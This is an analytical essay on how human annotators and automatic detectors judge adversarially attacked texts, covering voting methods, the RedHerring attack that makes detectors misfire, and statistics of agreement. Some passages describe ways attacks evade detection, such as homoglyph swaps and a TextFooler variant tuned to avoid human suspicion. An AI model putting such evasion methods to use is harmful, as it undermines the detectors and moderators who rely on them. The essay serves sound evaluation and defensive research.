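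If half the texts were attacked, about a third of all texts would get one "attacked" vote out of three. Such a text is almost as likely to be attacked as not, but a majority vote gives it the same label as a text that got no "attacked" votes. If a detector then flags it, the case is recorded as a clear disagreement between human and machine, even though the human votes were weak evidence either way. Publishing the vote counts would avoid this without any downside. Where attacks are rare, even a unanimous "attacked" vote is wrong four times out of five, so a moderation team that acted on unanimous votes would mostly remove innocent posts.

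### Giving better annotators more weight

A plain majority vote also counts every annotator equally. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 79% of the time. Anyone who knew which annotator was most accurate would do better to use that annotator's answers alone.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate annotators' skill without knowing the right answers. They had medical records in mind, where the truth about a patient is often unavailable. Applied to attacked texts, the method gives each annotator a separate hit rate $H$ and false-alarm rate $F$, and proceeds in a loop:

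1. Take the majority verdicts as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each annotator's $H$ and $F$ by comparing their answers with it.
3. Recalculate the probability that each text was attacked. Every "attacked" verdict multiplies the odds by that annotator's $H/F$, and every "unaltered" verdict multiplies them by $(1-H)/(1-F)$.
4. Repeat the last two steps, with these probabilities as the new provisional truth, until the numbers settle.

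In the example above, the good annotator's verdict carries odds of 9 to 1, and the other two together carry 2.25 to 1. When the other two both disagree with the good annotator, the model selects the good annotator's answer and gives it an 80% chance of being right. It also reports a probability for each text, which shows which decisions were close.

The method needs annotators who have each judged many of the same texts. Dyrmishi's participants judged ten texts each, which is far too few. Rusert's three annotators all judged the same 120 texts, but three annotators are too few to test the model's assumptions. The model estimates seven numbers, two for each annotator and the prevalence, and the eight possible vote patterns supply exactly seven independent frequencies, so it will fit almost any plausible data whether or not its assumptions hold.

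One of those assumptions is that annotators make independent mistakes. If two of the three share a misconception, such as treating every typo as an attack, the model may overestimate their skill because they agree, and give the least weight to the third annotator, who knows better. Weighting handles unequal skill well, but it doesn't correct for texts that mislead nearly everyone.

### Voting as a filter

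Researchers can use votes to decide which texts to keep rather than how to classify them. Wang, Xu and colleagues wanted attacks that fool language models but leave the correct label clear to people. Five qualified workers labelled each candidate, and the researchers kept it only if at least four chose the original text's label.

The paper says that only around 10% of the generated attacks passed, and its abstract says that about 90% either change the meaning or mislead people. The breakdown in the appendix doesn't support that second statement, because software had discarded most of the attacks before anyone voted. These are the figures for word-level attacks on film reviews:

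| Outcome | Share of successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Software removed it because it failed to fool two other models | 61.5% |
| Software removed it because more than 15% of the words had changed | 16.0% |
| Fewer than four of the five workers agreed on a label | 8.1% |
| At least four agreed, but on a different label from the original | 3.9% |
| Kept | 10.4% |

*From Adversarial GLUE, rounded.*

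Only about 22% of the attacks reached the workers, and 47% of those passed. On the other four tasks, between 29% and 42% of the attacks that reached the workers passed. Those rates are still low, since workers who label unaltered reviews with 89.2% accuracy and make independent mistakes would pass about 91% of those reviews under the same rule. So most of the rejections seem to come from the attacks, but the 10% figure greatly exaggerates how often people found an attack confusing.

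The filter is also a poor test of whether anyone would notice the attack. Among attacks on film reviews that reached the workers, 78% of the misspellings from a program called TextBugger passed, compared with 37% of TextFooler's synonym swaps. Misspellings often pass a vote on the label even though a moderator would easily spot them.

Filtering by agreement also makes the surviving texts look easier than the task was. On film reviews, Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.26 to 0.52 after filtering. Discarding texts on which people disagree is bound to raise agreement, though Wang, Xu and colleagues take the increase as a sign of quality. Their figure for human accuracy on the finished collection has a similar problem, because it compares one randomly chosen worker with the majority that worker helped to form. Every text had at least four matching votes out of five, so the expected score can't be lower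 than 80%. The reported averages range from 85% to 92%.

### Five readers who missed one article in 300

The best evidence that a human panel can work well comes from a related task, telling machine-written articles from human-written ones. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired five people who regularly used language models in their writing or editing work. Each read 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60, half from American newspapers and magazines and half written by a language model under the same headlines. In one batch, the model's articles were paraphrased sentence by sentence. In another, the model was given a list of the clues these readers relied on and told to avoid them.

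The majority vote of the five readers was wrong about only one article, which was machine-written but judged human. The best individual reader made 12 mistakes and the worst made 64. The only automatic detector that came close to the majority vote was the commercial system Pangram, whose better version made five mistakes. GPTZero, another commercial detector, made 23. The panel caught all 30 articles written to avoid the readers' clues, while the open-source detector Binoculars caught at most 7% of them.

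This is close to the one or two majority mistakes in 300 that would be expected if the five readers had erred independently, at the rates each showed in each batch. The readers' explanations suggest why their errors overlapped so little. One noticed that the models kept naming people Emily or Sarah, another looked for quotations that didn't sound like speech, and a third looked at how the article flowed. A 700-word article can contain all of these clues, so when one reader misses a clue, others who caught different ones can outvote that reader.

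The majority vote was perfect on the hardest batch even though one of the five readers caught none of its 30 machine-written articles. That reader had decided that contractions and slang were signs of a human author. The other four caught between 87% and 100%, enough to outvote that reader every time. A panel of three made up of this reader and the two next weakest on that batch would have been less reliable, because both of the others would have had to be right, which at their rates would happen about 80% of the time.

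Across all 300 articles, the same reader flagged 59% of the machine-written ones and 2% of the human-written ones. A plain vote gives this reader's "machine" and "human" verdicts the same weight. A Dawid–Skene model would give a "machine" verdict great weight, because it multiplies the odds that an article is machine-written by about 30, and would treat a "human" verdict as weak evidence.

Russell and colleagues wanted to find the upper limit of human ability, so they selected skilled readers. Only one of the first five people they tested did well. They recruited ten more with similar experience, four of whom passed a short test of difficult articles and scored at least 90% on the first full batch. Selection therefore partly explains the results on that batch, but the other 240 articles are a fair test, and the panel missed one of those. Four people with little or no experience of writing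 with language models flagged 57% of the machine-written articles and 52% of the human ones. A majority vote of three such readers would be right about 54% of the time, which is barely better than one reader alone.

Skill explains only part of the difference from the attack surveys. A machine-written article shows signs of the model's style in every paragraph, while an attacked review of 20 words may contain only one or two substitutions in otherwise human prose. Readers of such a review mostly have to judge the same odd word, so their mistakes probably overlap more. The panel also worked slowly, with each reader judging roughly 8 to 12 articles an hour, and Russell and colleagues accept that manual review on this scale is impractical for moderating online forums.

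### Whether later work agrees

Other studies support the finding that some individuals are very good at recognising machine-written text. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 87.6% across nine languages for 19 researchers and practitioners who worked with language models. Most of them chose the human text from a pair, which is easier than judging one text alone. The two tests with single texts, each with one annotator, gave 80.0% for Russian academic summaries and 50.1% for Arabic tweets. The tweets are closer in length to the reviews in the attack surveys, and accuracy on them was about the level of guessing. In *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026), one informed reader correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to research papers. Claude generated all the machine-written introductions.

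Ordinary readers remain poor at telling machine-written text from human writing. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people and found no reliable difference between their ratings of the two. Professional knowledge of the subject doesn't seem to be enough either. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) gathers studies in which spine surgeons couldn't tell which applicants' personal statements a machine had written, and therapists couldn't tell which psychological advice came from a colleague. Practice with feedback may matter more. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), people who were told after each text whether they were right improved significantly, while those without feedback made the most errors when they felt most confident.

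The human panel's advantage over software has not lasted. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on about 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Out of 9,687 human-written texts, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. A panel of five careful readers could at best match these results, and would cost far more. The research team includes Russell, Karpinska, Iyyer and a researcher from Pangram's maker.

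*Frankentext* (2025) is a better guide to attacked texts because its stories are mostly human-written passages that a language model selected and joined. On average, annotators recognised 56% of these stories as probably machine-written, while the version of Pangram available at the time caught 33%. If three readers each caught 56% independently, a majority vote would catch 59%.

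## Agreement between annotators and a detector

A moderator who sees a detector's verdict on a text may disagree with it. Rusert measured how often human judgments and a detector's verdicts conflict. Three annotators labelled the same 120 texts: 40 unaltered, 40 altered by ordinary PWWS attacks, and 40 altered by Rusert's own attack, RedHerring. RedHerring edits a text so that the detector flags it but the classifier still labels it correctly.

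The annotators saw the classifier's label and the detector's verdict with each text, and said whether an attack was happening. Beforehand they labelled five practice texts and got an explanation of anything they had wrong. Each earned $20, or about 17 cents a text. Rusert took the majority answer for each text and compared it with the detector's:

| Texts | Agreement with the detector |
|---|---|
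| Edited by RedHerring | 41% |
| Attacked with PWWS | 67% |
| Unaltered | 87% |

*From Rusert.*

The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.31. Rusert takes the 41% as evidence that RedHerring makes people distrust the detector. But the percentages are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't report how often the annotators were right or how many texts in each group the detector flagged. It also doesn't specify which of its four datasets the texts came from or which of its three detectors supplied the verdicts.

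### Two questions with different answers

The instructions begin with the question of whether someone modified the text "to trick the classifier to give the wrong label" and end with the question of whether the text "has been modified by an attacker". The right answer to both is no for unaltered texts and yes for PWWS attacks. For RedHerring texts, the right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, because a program modified them on an attacker's behalf to trick the detector, not the classifier.

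Elsewhere in the paper, Rusert counts every flag on a RedHerring text as a false alarm, which fits the opening question, but an annotator could reasonably answer the closing question instead. In one example, RedHerring changes a film review's "passionate, if somewhat flawed, treatment" to read "somewhat heavily flawed". An annotator who notices the clumsy phrase and concludes that an attacker altered the text will correctly agree with the detector.

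The 41% score on the RedHerring texts is hard to interpret because a perfect annotator could score 0% or 100%, depending on which question they answered. If a detector flagged all 80 edited texts and nothing else, an annotator who knew exactly what had happened to every text would agree with it on none of the RedHerring texts when answering the opening question and on all of them when answering the closing question. The annotators who scored 41% may have missed the edits, or noticed them and decided that they didn't count.

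The ambiguity could also lower agreement between annotators. Two annotators who made no mistakes but read the question differently would agree on 80 of the 120 texts. One would call a third of the texts attacked and the other would call two thirds attacked, so chance would give 44% agreement and their kappa would be only 0.40.

The examples in the instructions don't make clear which question the annotators were meant to answer. They include "great" changed to "gr8", a space inside "worst", a zero in "n0t" and "horrible person" changed to "heinous human". All of them show someone trying to fool a classifier, and none shows an edit aimed at a detector. Only a few look like the word-level edits that the annotators were about to see. The practice round may have cleared this up, since explaining a single RedHerring text would have told the annotators which answer Rusert wanted, but the paper doesn't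 say what the five practice texts were.

### Judging by the labels

The instructions tell annotators to use the classifier's and detector's labels to reach their answer. Annotators could therefore answer without looking for edits.

An annotator could take a shortcut and call a text attacked whenever the classifier's label is wrong. This would catch every PWWS attack that worked and treat every RedHerring text whose label stayed right as not attacked. But it would also wrongly flag unaltered texts that the classifier mislabels. In Rusert's main experiment, nearly all classifiers mislabelled between 5% and 15% of unaltered texts. The instructions state twice that the detector can make mistakes, but they don't mention that the classifier also mislabels unaltered texts.

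Another shortcut is to copy the detector. The three annotators can't all have relied entirely on the same shortcut. If all three had copied the detector, their agreement with it would have been 100% in every group, and if all three had followed the classifier rule, their kappa with one another would have been close to 1. One annotator may still have relied entirely on one shortcut, and any of them may have used both some of the time.

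Experiments on other labelling tasks suggest that people change their answers when they can see machine labels. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in quotes from community discussions, with five people to each quote. Some were shown labels suggested by a language model. They adopted these suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly, and language models scored significantly higher when graded against the resulting labels. People failed simple comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without, so the suggestions didn't obviously make them careless.

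That task is subjective, so a suggested theme is often as defensible as any other. A suggested label may influence annotators less when a text contains an odd word they can point to. But many attacked texts contain nothing so obvious, and an unsure annotator then has good reason to rely on the detector.

Annotators can also agree more with one another when they see the same suggestions. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025) compared people who labelled video with and without an AI's first draft. Agreement between annotators was 0.67 with the draft and 0.62 without, on a scale where 1 is perfect. According to the paper, the draft could have removed some arbitrary differences in where people marked the start of an event, or everyone could have moved towards the AI's labels. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016) cites a 1993 study in which people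 also agreed more about the parts of speech in a text when they corrected a program's output than when they started from nothing.

A model's suggestions don't always influence annotators much. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (2019) found signs that suggestions biased experts towards the model that made them, but experts who had seen suggestions agreed with those who hadn't about as well as experts without suggestions agreed with each other.

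In Rusert's study, 0.31 may therefore overstate how much the three annotators would have agreed from the text alone. The wording of the question has the opposite effect, and nothing in the paper shows which effect was larger. A second group of annotators who judged the same texts with the labels hidden would have shown how visible the edits were, and the difference between the two groups' answers would have measured the labels' influence.

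### A percentage that 40 votes cannot produce

With three annotators and a yes-or-no question, every text has a majority answer, so agreement over 40 texts must be a multiple of 2.5%. Sixteen matches make 40% and seventeen make 42.5%, so no method of rounding produces 41%. The other two figures, 67% and 87%, could come from 27 and 35 matches (67.5% and 87.5%) if someone dropped the decimals instead of rounding.

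Psychologists call this kind of check GRIM, a test for averages that cannot arise from whole-number data. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) warns that a failure often means only that the checker divided by the wrong number. In one dispute, critics found that averages in a set of experiments on smell failed the test. The researchers replied that each average combined two or three ratings per participant, and some of the averages passed with the larger denominator.

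The figures here may also be the average agreement of individual annotators with the detector, in which case the paper is wrong to describe them as majority votes. The three annotators together gave 120 answers in each group, and 49, 80 and 104 matches out of 120 round to 41%, 67% and 87%. This is probably the simplest explanation, but the fit is no evidence for it. With 120 answers, each match changes the result by only 0.83 percentage points, so any whole percentage would fit.

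One missing text in each group would also explain the figures, because 16, 26 and 34 matches out of 39 round to the same three percentages. No other group size up to 40 fits all three percentages. That is a more surprising coincidence, but Rusert doesn't mention leaving out any texts.

The version Rusert published in the proceedings of a 2025 conference repeats the same percentages and description, so it doesn't resolve the matter. Rusert has shared code and examples, but the paper gives no vote counts. Anyone with the 360 individual answers could settle it in minutes. Nothing suggests anything worse than a mistake in the description, and the GRIM commentary stresses that a failed check doesn't by itself prove fabrication.

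The slip matters because a majority vote can match the detector at a different rate than single answers do. If the percentages describe single answers, and the annotators were equally likely to match the detector on every text in a group, independently of one another, then their majority would have matched it on 36% of the RedHerring texts, 74% of the PWWS texts and 95% of the unaltered ones. That contrast is sharper than the published one. Without the assumptions of equal likelihood and independence, the majority could have matched the detector on as few as 5 of the 40 RedHerring texts or as many as 24, depending on how the 49 matching answers were distributed.

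### How precise the figures are

Forty texts is a small sample. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, which Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, recommend for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed share, $n$ is the number of texts, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The more familiar method takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it is unreliable when the share is near 0% or 100%. If people had matched the detector on all 40 texts, it would give an interval of 100% to 100%, even though 40 texts are too few to establish perfect agreement. The Wilson interval would run from 91% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes this flaw, and *How to Run Statistics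 over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which tested several methods on simulated and real AI evaluations, recommends Wilson for yes-or-no results.

| Texts | Agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Edited by RedHerring | 41% | 27–56% |
| Attacked with PWWS | 67% | 52–80% |
| Unaltered | 87% | 73–94% |

*Intervals calculated from the published percentages, with 40 texts in each group.*

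The order of the groups is fairly secure, but the sizes of the gaps are uncertain. Agreement was 26 points lower on RedHerring texts than on PWWS texts, with an interval from about 4 to 45 points. It was 20 points lower on PWWS texts than on unaltered texts, but that gap could be as small as 1 point or as large as 37. Only the gap between RedHerring and unaltered texts is clearly large, at 25 points or more.

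If the percentages describe 120 individual answers, the intervals are somewhat narrower. The interval for RedHerring would shrink to 32–50% if all 120 answers were independent, but they aren't, because three people judging the same text respond to the same words and labels.

These intervals don't account for the choice of annotators, which could matter as much as the choice of texts when there are only three annotators. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) asked people to check figures that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions. Participants with a more negative attitude towards AI corrected its figures more often. They were more accurate overall, but they also changed more entries that had been right. More than half of the participants didn't answer the questions about attitude, so the pattern is uncertain. If it holds for attack detection, having two sceptics among three annotators would lower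 agreement with any detector, whatever the attack.

### How much agreement to expect

Low agreement between a person and a detector looks like a sign that something is wrong. It is also what happens when two fairly good judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose the person is right with probability $h$ and the detector with probability $d$, and that once we know whether a text was attacked, a mistake by one tells us nothing about a mistake by the other. On a yes-or-no question they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

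$$A = hd + (1-h)(1-d)$$

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) uses this formula to compare people with image classifiers. People in the two larger yes-or-no surveys of attacked texts were right about 69% of the time. By the formula, they and a detector that is right 90% of the time would both be right on 62% of the texts and both wrong on 3%, so they would agree on 65%.

| Human accuracy | Detector right 70% of the time | 90% | 100% |
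|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 54% | 58% | 60% |
| 69% | 58% | 65% | 69% |
| 77% | 61% | 72% | 77% |
| 90% | 66% | 82% | 90% |

*Expected agreement, calculated from the formula. The 77% is the accuracy of a majority of three independent people who are each right 69% of the time.*

A perfect detector would agree with these readers on only 69% of texts, because every mistake they made would count as a disagreement. Replacing a detector that is 90% accurate with a perfect one would raise agreement by only 4 points. The formula also gives the same agreement for a 69% accurate reader and a 90% accurate detector as it does with those accuracies swapped, so the agreement rate alone can't show which of the two is more accurate.

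When accuracy differs between attacked and unaltered texts, the formula must be applied to each separately. If three independent readers had the hit and false-alarm rates that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured, and FGWS performed at its published rates for PWWS attacks on IMDb reviews, the readers' majority verdict would match the detector's on 58% of attacked texts and 81% of unaltered ones. Rusert's figures, 67% for PWWS and 87% for unaltered texts, are a little higher but well within the intervals, so ordinary human and detector error is enough to explain them.

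The 87% agreement on unaltered texts hints that the labels influenced the annotators, but only weakly, because its interval reaches down to 73%. If both judges are right more often than not and make unrelated mistakes, their agreement can't exceed the accuracy of either one. Agreement of 87% would then require a detector that passes at least 87% of unaltered texts. In Rusert's main experiment, the detectors passed between 48.7% and 92.1% of unaltered texts, and reached 87% in only 11 of the 40 combinations of dataset, classifier and detector. Perhaps the annotators saw one of the better combinations, or Rusert picked texts that the detector got right. Otherwise, the annotators probably followed the detector on some of its mistakes.

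Rearranging the formula gives

$$A - \tfrac{1}{2} = 2\left(h - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(d - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Agreement falls below 50% only when one of the judges is wrong more often than right. RedHerring texts are designed to cause this, but which judge is mostly wrong depends on which answer counts as correct. Suppose the detector flagged all 40 texts. Its agreement with the annotators is then 41%, whichever answer is correct. If the correct answer is "not attacked", the detector was wrong every time and the annotators were right 59% of the time. If it is "attacked", the detector was right every time and the annotators were right 41% of the time.

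The detector may not have flagged all 40 texts, though. In the main experiment, the detectors did not flag between 3.0% and 75.4% of the texts that RedHerring had edited, and Rusert doesn't say whether the human study used only successful attacks. If the detector flagged 24 of the 40 and the annotators flagged none, agreement would be 40%, almost the published figure. Agreement would also be 40% if the detector flagged all 40 and the annotators flagged 16. The published figure therefore doesn't show how many of the texts flagged by the detector were also flagged by the annotators, which would be none in the first case and 40% in the second.

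All of this assumes that the reader's mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If a reader who is right 69% of the time and a detector that is right 90% of the time never err on the same text, they agree on 59% of texts. If the reader also errs wherever the detector does, they agree on 79%. Where a real pair falls in that range can be measured with the error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues, which is Cohen's kappa calculated on whether each answer was right or wrong. For pictures reduced to line drawings, and for pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, they found that people and neural networks shared barely more mistakes than expected by chance. People shared clearly more mistakes with one another. The same calculation would be easy for PWWS and unaltered texts, but for RedHerring texts someone would first have to decide which answer is right.

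### Kappa between people and a detector

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it doesn't work when calculated separately for each of the three groups. If the detector flags all 40 RedHerring texts, kappa is zero whether people flag 10% of the texts or 90%, because the detector has given the same answer every time. The same happens on unaltered texts if the detector passes them all. A meaningful kappa requires pooling texts that the detector flagged with texts that it passed.

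Rusert doesn't report a pooled value, and the published figures don't determine one, but a hypothetical case gives an idea of its size. Suppose the detector flagged all 80 edited texts and none of the unaltered ones, and read the percentages as shares of single answers:

| | Detector flags the text | Detector passes the text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator says "attacked" | 129 | 16 | 145 |
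| Annotator says "not attacked" | 111 | 104 | 215 |
| Total | 240 | 120 | 360 |

*Hypothetical. The counts follow from the published percentages only if the detector flagged every edited text and no others.*

Observed agreement is 233 out of 360, or 64.7%, and chance agreement is 46.8%, so kappa is about 0.34. This result doesn't depend heavily on the detector being perfect. If the detector had caught 80% of the PWWS attacks, wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered texts and still flagged every RedHerring text, kappa would be between 0.29 and 0.36.

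In this hypothetical case, the kappa of 0.34 is close to the 0.31 that the annotators reached with one another, so the detector agreed with a typical annotator about as well as another annotator did. Researchers often compare these two values to judge whether a machine can stand in for a human judge. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) makes this comparison for faults in AI-generated images. An annotating program built on Claude Opus 5 reached a kappa of 0.68 with the human labels on the images used to develop it, compared with 0.46 when the model was asked directly to pick one of four labels. The paper concludes that the program agrees with the human labels nearly as well as people agree with each other.

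Such comparisons are fair only if both values measure agreement with the same kind of judge. If Rusert's percentages are majority votes, the calculation still gives 0.34, but that value measures the detector's agreement with a panel, while 0.31 measures agreement between individual annotators. A panel is usually more consistent than its members, so the detector's kappa with a single annotator would probably be below 0.34.

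The value is also imprecise, with an interval from about 0.18 to 0.50 if the data are treated as 120 independent texts. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, found in simulations that an interval for kappa still spans about 0.2 with 400 trials, and they suggest at least 1,000 trials per judge. With 120 texts, researchers can show that people and a detector agree more than chance would predict, but not whether they agree more or less than two people do.

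Klein and colleagues also point out that kappa can't be high when two judges give an answer at very different rates. In the hypothetical table, the annotators call 40% of the texts attacked and the detector 67%. Even if the detector also flagged every text the annotators flagged, kappa would be only 0.50. Much of the shortfall from perfect agreement would arise because the annotators are more reluctant to say "attacked".

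The pooled kappa depends on how many texts of each kind the experimenter includes. A third of Rusert's texts came from an attack designed to make the detector look wrong. Without them, the same assumptions give a kappa of 0.53. A real website would have a different mix. A moderator in Rusert's pipeline sees only posts that the detector has flagged, and kappa for those posts is always zero. The moderator would rarely see the agreement on unaltered texts that raises the pooled value.

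Klein and colleagues show that when two judges use each answer equally often, kappa equals the share of answers that one copies from the other, if the rest are unrelated. Their model, adjusted for unequal rates, can show how much of the agreement the visible verdicts could explain. Annotators who never read the texts, but copied the detector on two fifths of them and called the rest "attacked" at random 22% of the time, would reproduce every number in the hypothetical table, including the kappa of 0.34. They would also have a kappa of about 0.15 with one another, half that of Rusert's annotators, only because they copied the same detector.

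These imaginary annotators would agree with the detector on 54% of RedHerring texts and 54% of PWWS texts. Rusert's annotators agreed with it on 41% and 67%, respectively, so they probably used something besides the detector's verdict. They may have noticed that PWWS replaces words with strange synonyms, while RedHerring often adds a single word that fits. Or they may have noticed only that the classifier mislabeled one of the two groups, which takes no skill at spotting attacks.

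## Why people and detectors reach different verdicts

Readers can judge a text only by its words, while WDR, FGWS and UAPAD rely on how the classifier responds to it. A person and a detector can therefore disagree about a text even when both perform well.

### What makes readers suspicious

Just before asking whether a text was computer-altered, Dyrmishi and colleagues asked how clear its meaning was. The two answers are closely related:

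| Meaning of the attacked text | Called computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

*From Dyrmishi and colleagues.*

Readers suspected the clearest attacked texts only slightly more often than unaltered ones, which they suspected 21.4% of the time. Across the nine attacks, those with less clear texts on average also tended to draw more suspicion. The correlation between clarity and suspicion, calculated from the published averages, is −0.79. BAE is the main exception. Its texts were about as clear as the average, but only FGA's drew less suspicion. The same person gave both answers about a text, one right after the other, so calling it unclear may have prompted some people to call it altered.

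Readers often suspected that a text had been altered without knowing where. In texts they had called altered, they identified only 45% of the changed words. They suspected texts from BERT-Attack and Kuleshov, two word-swapping attacks, equally often (63.9%), but found 30.3% of the changed words for BERT-Attack and 57.6% for Kuleshov. BERT-Attack picks words that fit their neighbours, so perhaps no single word looks wrong even though the text as a whole makes less sense. Its texts were indeed less clear, averaging 2.40 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.71 for Kuleshov.

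The same coding mistake that seems to have reversed Dyrmishi and colleagues' ranking of attacks by grammar probably also led them to conclude that grammar errors did not make readers more suspicious. Readers called 44.6% of attacked texts altered when they had answered "yes" to the grammar question, and 73.0% when they had answered "no". If "yes" meant that the text followed grammar rules, bad grammar was a strong reason for suspicion.

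That reading would also explain the paper's odd result that an automatic grammar checker found more errors in heavily edited texts while readers supposedly reported fewer. If "yes" meant good grammar, the readers and the checker agree. The team has published the individual answers, so anyone could check this.

The grammar checker missed much of what readers noticed. It found errors in 17.7% of attacked texts. When readers saw the originals alongside and were asked whether the attack had introduced errors, they said yes for 40.6%. Readers may count a badly chosen word as a grammar error, while a checker looks only for patterns covered by its rules. An attacker who runs texts through a grammar checker will therefore remove only some of the flaws that people see.

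### Odd wording and the classifier's reaction

The detector in *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) first looks for words that seem out of place, much as a person would, but its verdict depends on how a classifier's output changes when those words are hidden. It uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to tell original words from replacements, to pick the five most suspicious words in a text. It then blanks out those words and runs the classifier on both versions. If the classifier's confidence in the original label changes by more than about 30 percentage points, the detector flags the text.

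Readers can do only the first step, which is to spot words that look out of place. They would surely notice "hoax battalion leiter", which an attack had substituted for "fraud squad chief" in a news item, but they may also notice strange words that were in the original text. Tonni and colleagues suggest that "tearjerker", "brogue" and "accentuating" may explain why half of the judges suspected one unaltered review. According to Zhu and colleagues, the most out-of-place words in unaltered text are usually names, rare terms or connecting words. Blanking these out rarely changes the classifier's label, so the second step clears many unaltered texts that look odd.

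Zhu and colleagues also tested detectors that use only one of these two kinds of evidence. One of them measures perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds the words of a text, and never consults the classifier. WDR does the reverse, using the classifier's reactions and ignoring the wording. With each detector set to allow 10% false alarms, these are the shares of attacks they caught in IMDb reviews:

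| Attack | Perplexity (wording only) | WDR (reaction only) | RTD-Guard (both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43.9% | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| PWWS | 33.3% | 92.5% | 98.1% |
| BAE | 23.7% | 95.9% | 98.0% |
| Stricter TextFooler | 24.6% | 98.2% | 96.3% |

*From Zhu and colleagues.*

Human readers perform about as well as the perplexity detector. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured a sensitivity ($d'$) of 1.05 for readers, which would correspond to catching about 41% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. The comparison is rough, because those readers saw much shorter texts and a different mix of attacks. The perplexity scores also come from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and a current model might detect many more attacks from the wording. Still, the table makes it plausible that readers do worse than detectors mainly because they can't see how the classifier responds, and that more careful reading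 would close only part of the gap.

Some edits leave the displayed text looking the same, such as swapping a letter for a lookalike from another alphabet, so only a machine can find them. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), these swaps got past a detector of AI-written text in 41% of cases, and converting the letters back cut this to 2%.

### Predicting suspicion automatically

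Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers who design attacks often use automatic scores to check that readers won't notice their texts. Most of these scores measure how similar the attacked text is to the original. Tonni and colleagues compared eleven of these scores with their workers' suspicion ratings and found almost no relationship. The correlations ranged from −0.138 to 0.023, where −1 would mean that suspicion always fell as similarity rose.

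You and Lowd found the same problem with poisoned film reviews. One type of poison inserts a fixed phrase, producing sentences like "routine, harmless diversion and I watch this 3D movie little else." The students caught this type most often, but it scored highest of all ten types on ParaScore, which measures how well a paraphrase matches the original. Across the ten types, the correlation between ParaScore and the share of texts that students missed is −0.12, whereas a useful measure of subtlety would have a strong positive correlation. This seems to be because inserting a phrase leaves every other word in place, which keeps the similarity score high, while a reader who has never seen the original notices only that the sentence makes no sense.

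Tonni and colleagues then trained models to predict the suspicion ratings directly. The best one averages the predictions of a BERT model that reads the text and a model that uses 322 numerical features, including the share of changed words, grammar scores and the outputs of attack detectors. Its predictions correlated at 0.515 with the median of three workers' ratings.

A correlation of 0.515 looks mediocre, but the workers disagreed so much that no model could have done much better. Judging by the spread of each sentence's three ratings, even a perfect prediction of the average worker's opinion would have a correlation of only about 0.6 with the median of three ratings. This rough estimate assumes that these sentences had the same overall mix of ratings as the whole survey. The 0.515 also somewhat overstates how well the model did, because it is the best result from more than twenty models.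 Disagreement doesn't explain why the similarity scores did so poorly. Most of the ratings they were compared with came from one worker per sentence, which puts the limit at about 0.4, but their correlations were still far below that.

People's suspicion seems to have little to do with what detectors measure. A model trained only on ratings of original sentences predicted suspicion across the whole test set better than models trained on any one attack, with a correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.15 to 0.22. It also did better on misspelled sentences than the model trained on them. Much of what makes people suspicious therefore seems to be present in ordinary, unaltered writing.

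NNIF is a detector that examines which training examples most influenced the classifier's answer. When Tonni and colleagues gave its outputs to four language models along with the text, the correlations were 0.27 to 0.32, compared with 0.34 to 0.40 for the same four models with the text alone. The two sets of models also differed in how they were built, so NNIF's outputs may not have caused the drop, but there is no sign that they helped.

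An attacker can use even an imperfect prediction of suspicion to make adversarial texts less suspicious to people. Tonni and colleagues changed TextFooler so that its texts still had to fool the classifier but also had to have a predicted suspicion below 2.5 on the five-point scale. They tested it on 23 reviews for which the ordinary version had produced especially suspicious texts, and asked five workers which version of each review seemed human-written. The majority chose the new version for 18 of the 23. When workers rated the texts one at a time, the mean suspicion fell from 2.61 to 2.26.

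### Language models as substitute readers

Researchers can also use a language model instead of recruiting people. Tonni and colleagues gave a 2023 version of GPT-4 three scored examples and had it rate sentences on the same scale as their workers. They concluded from the spread of its ratings that it was better at detecting attacks than at predicting human suspicion.

Detecting attacks and substituting for human readers are different tasks. A substitute has to miss the edits that people miss and flag the unaltered sentences that people flag. A newer model that is better at detecting attacks could therefore be an even worse substitute unless someone trains it to imitate readers' mistakes.

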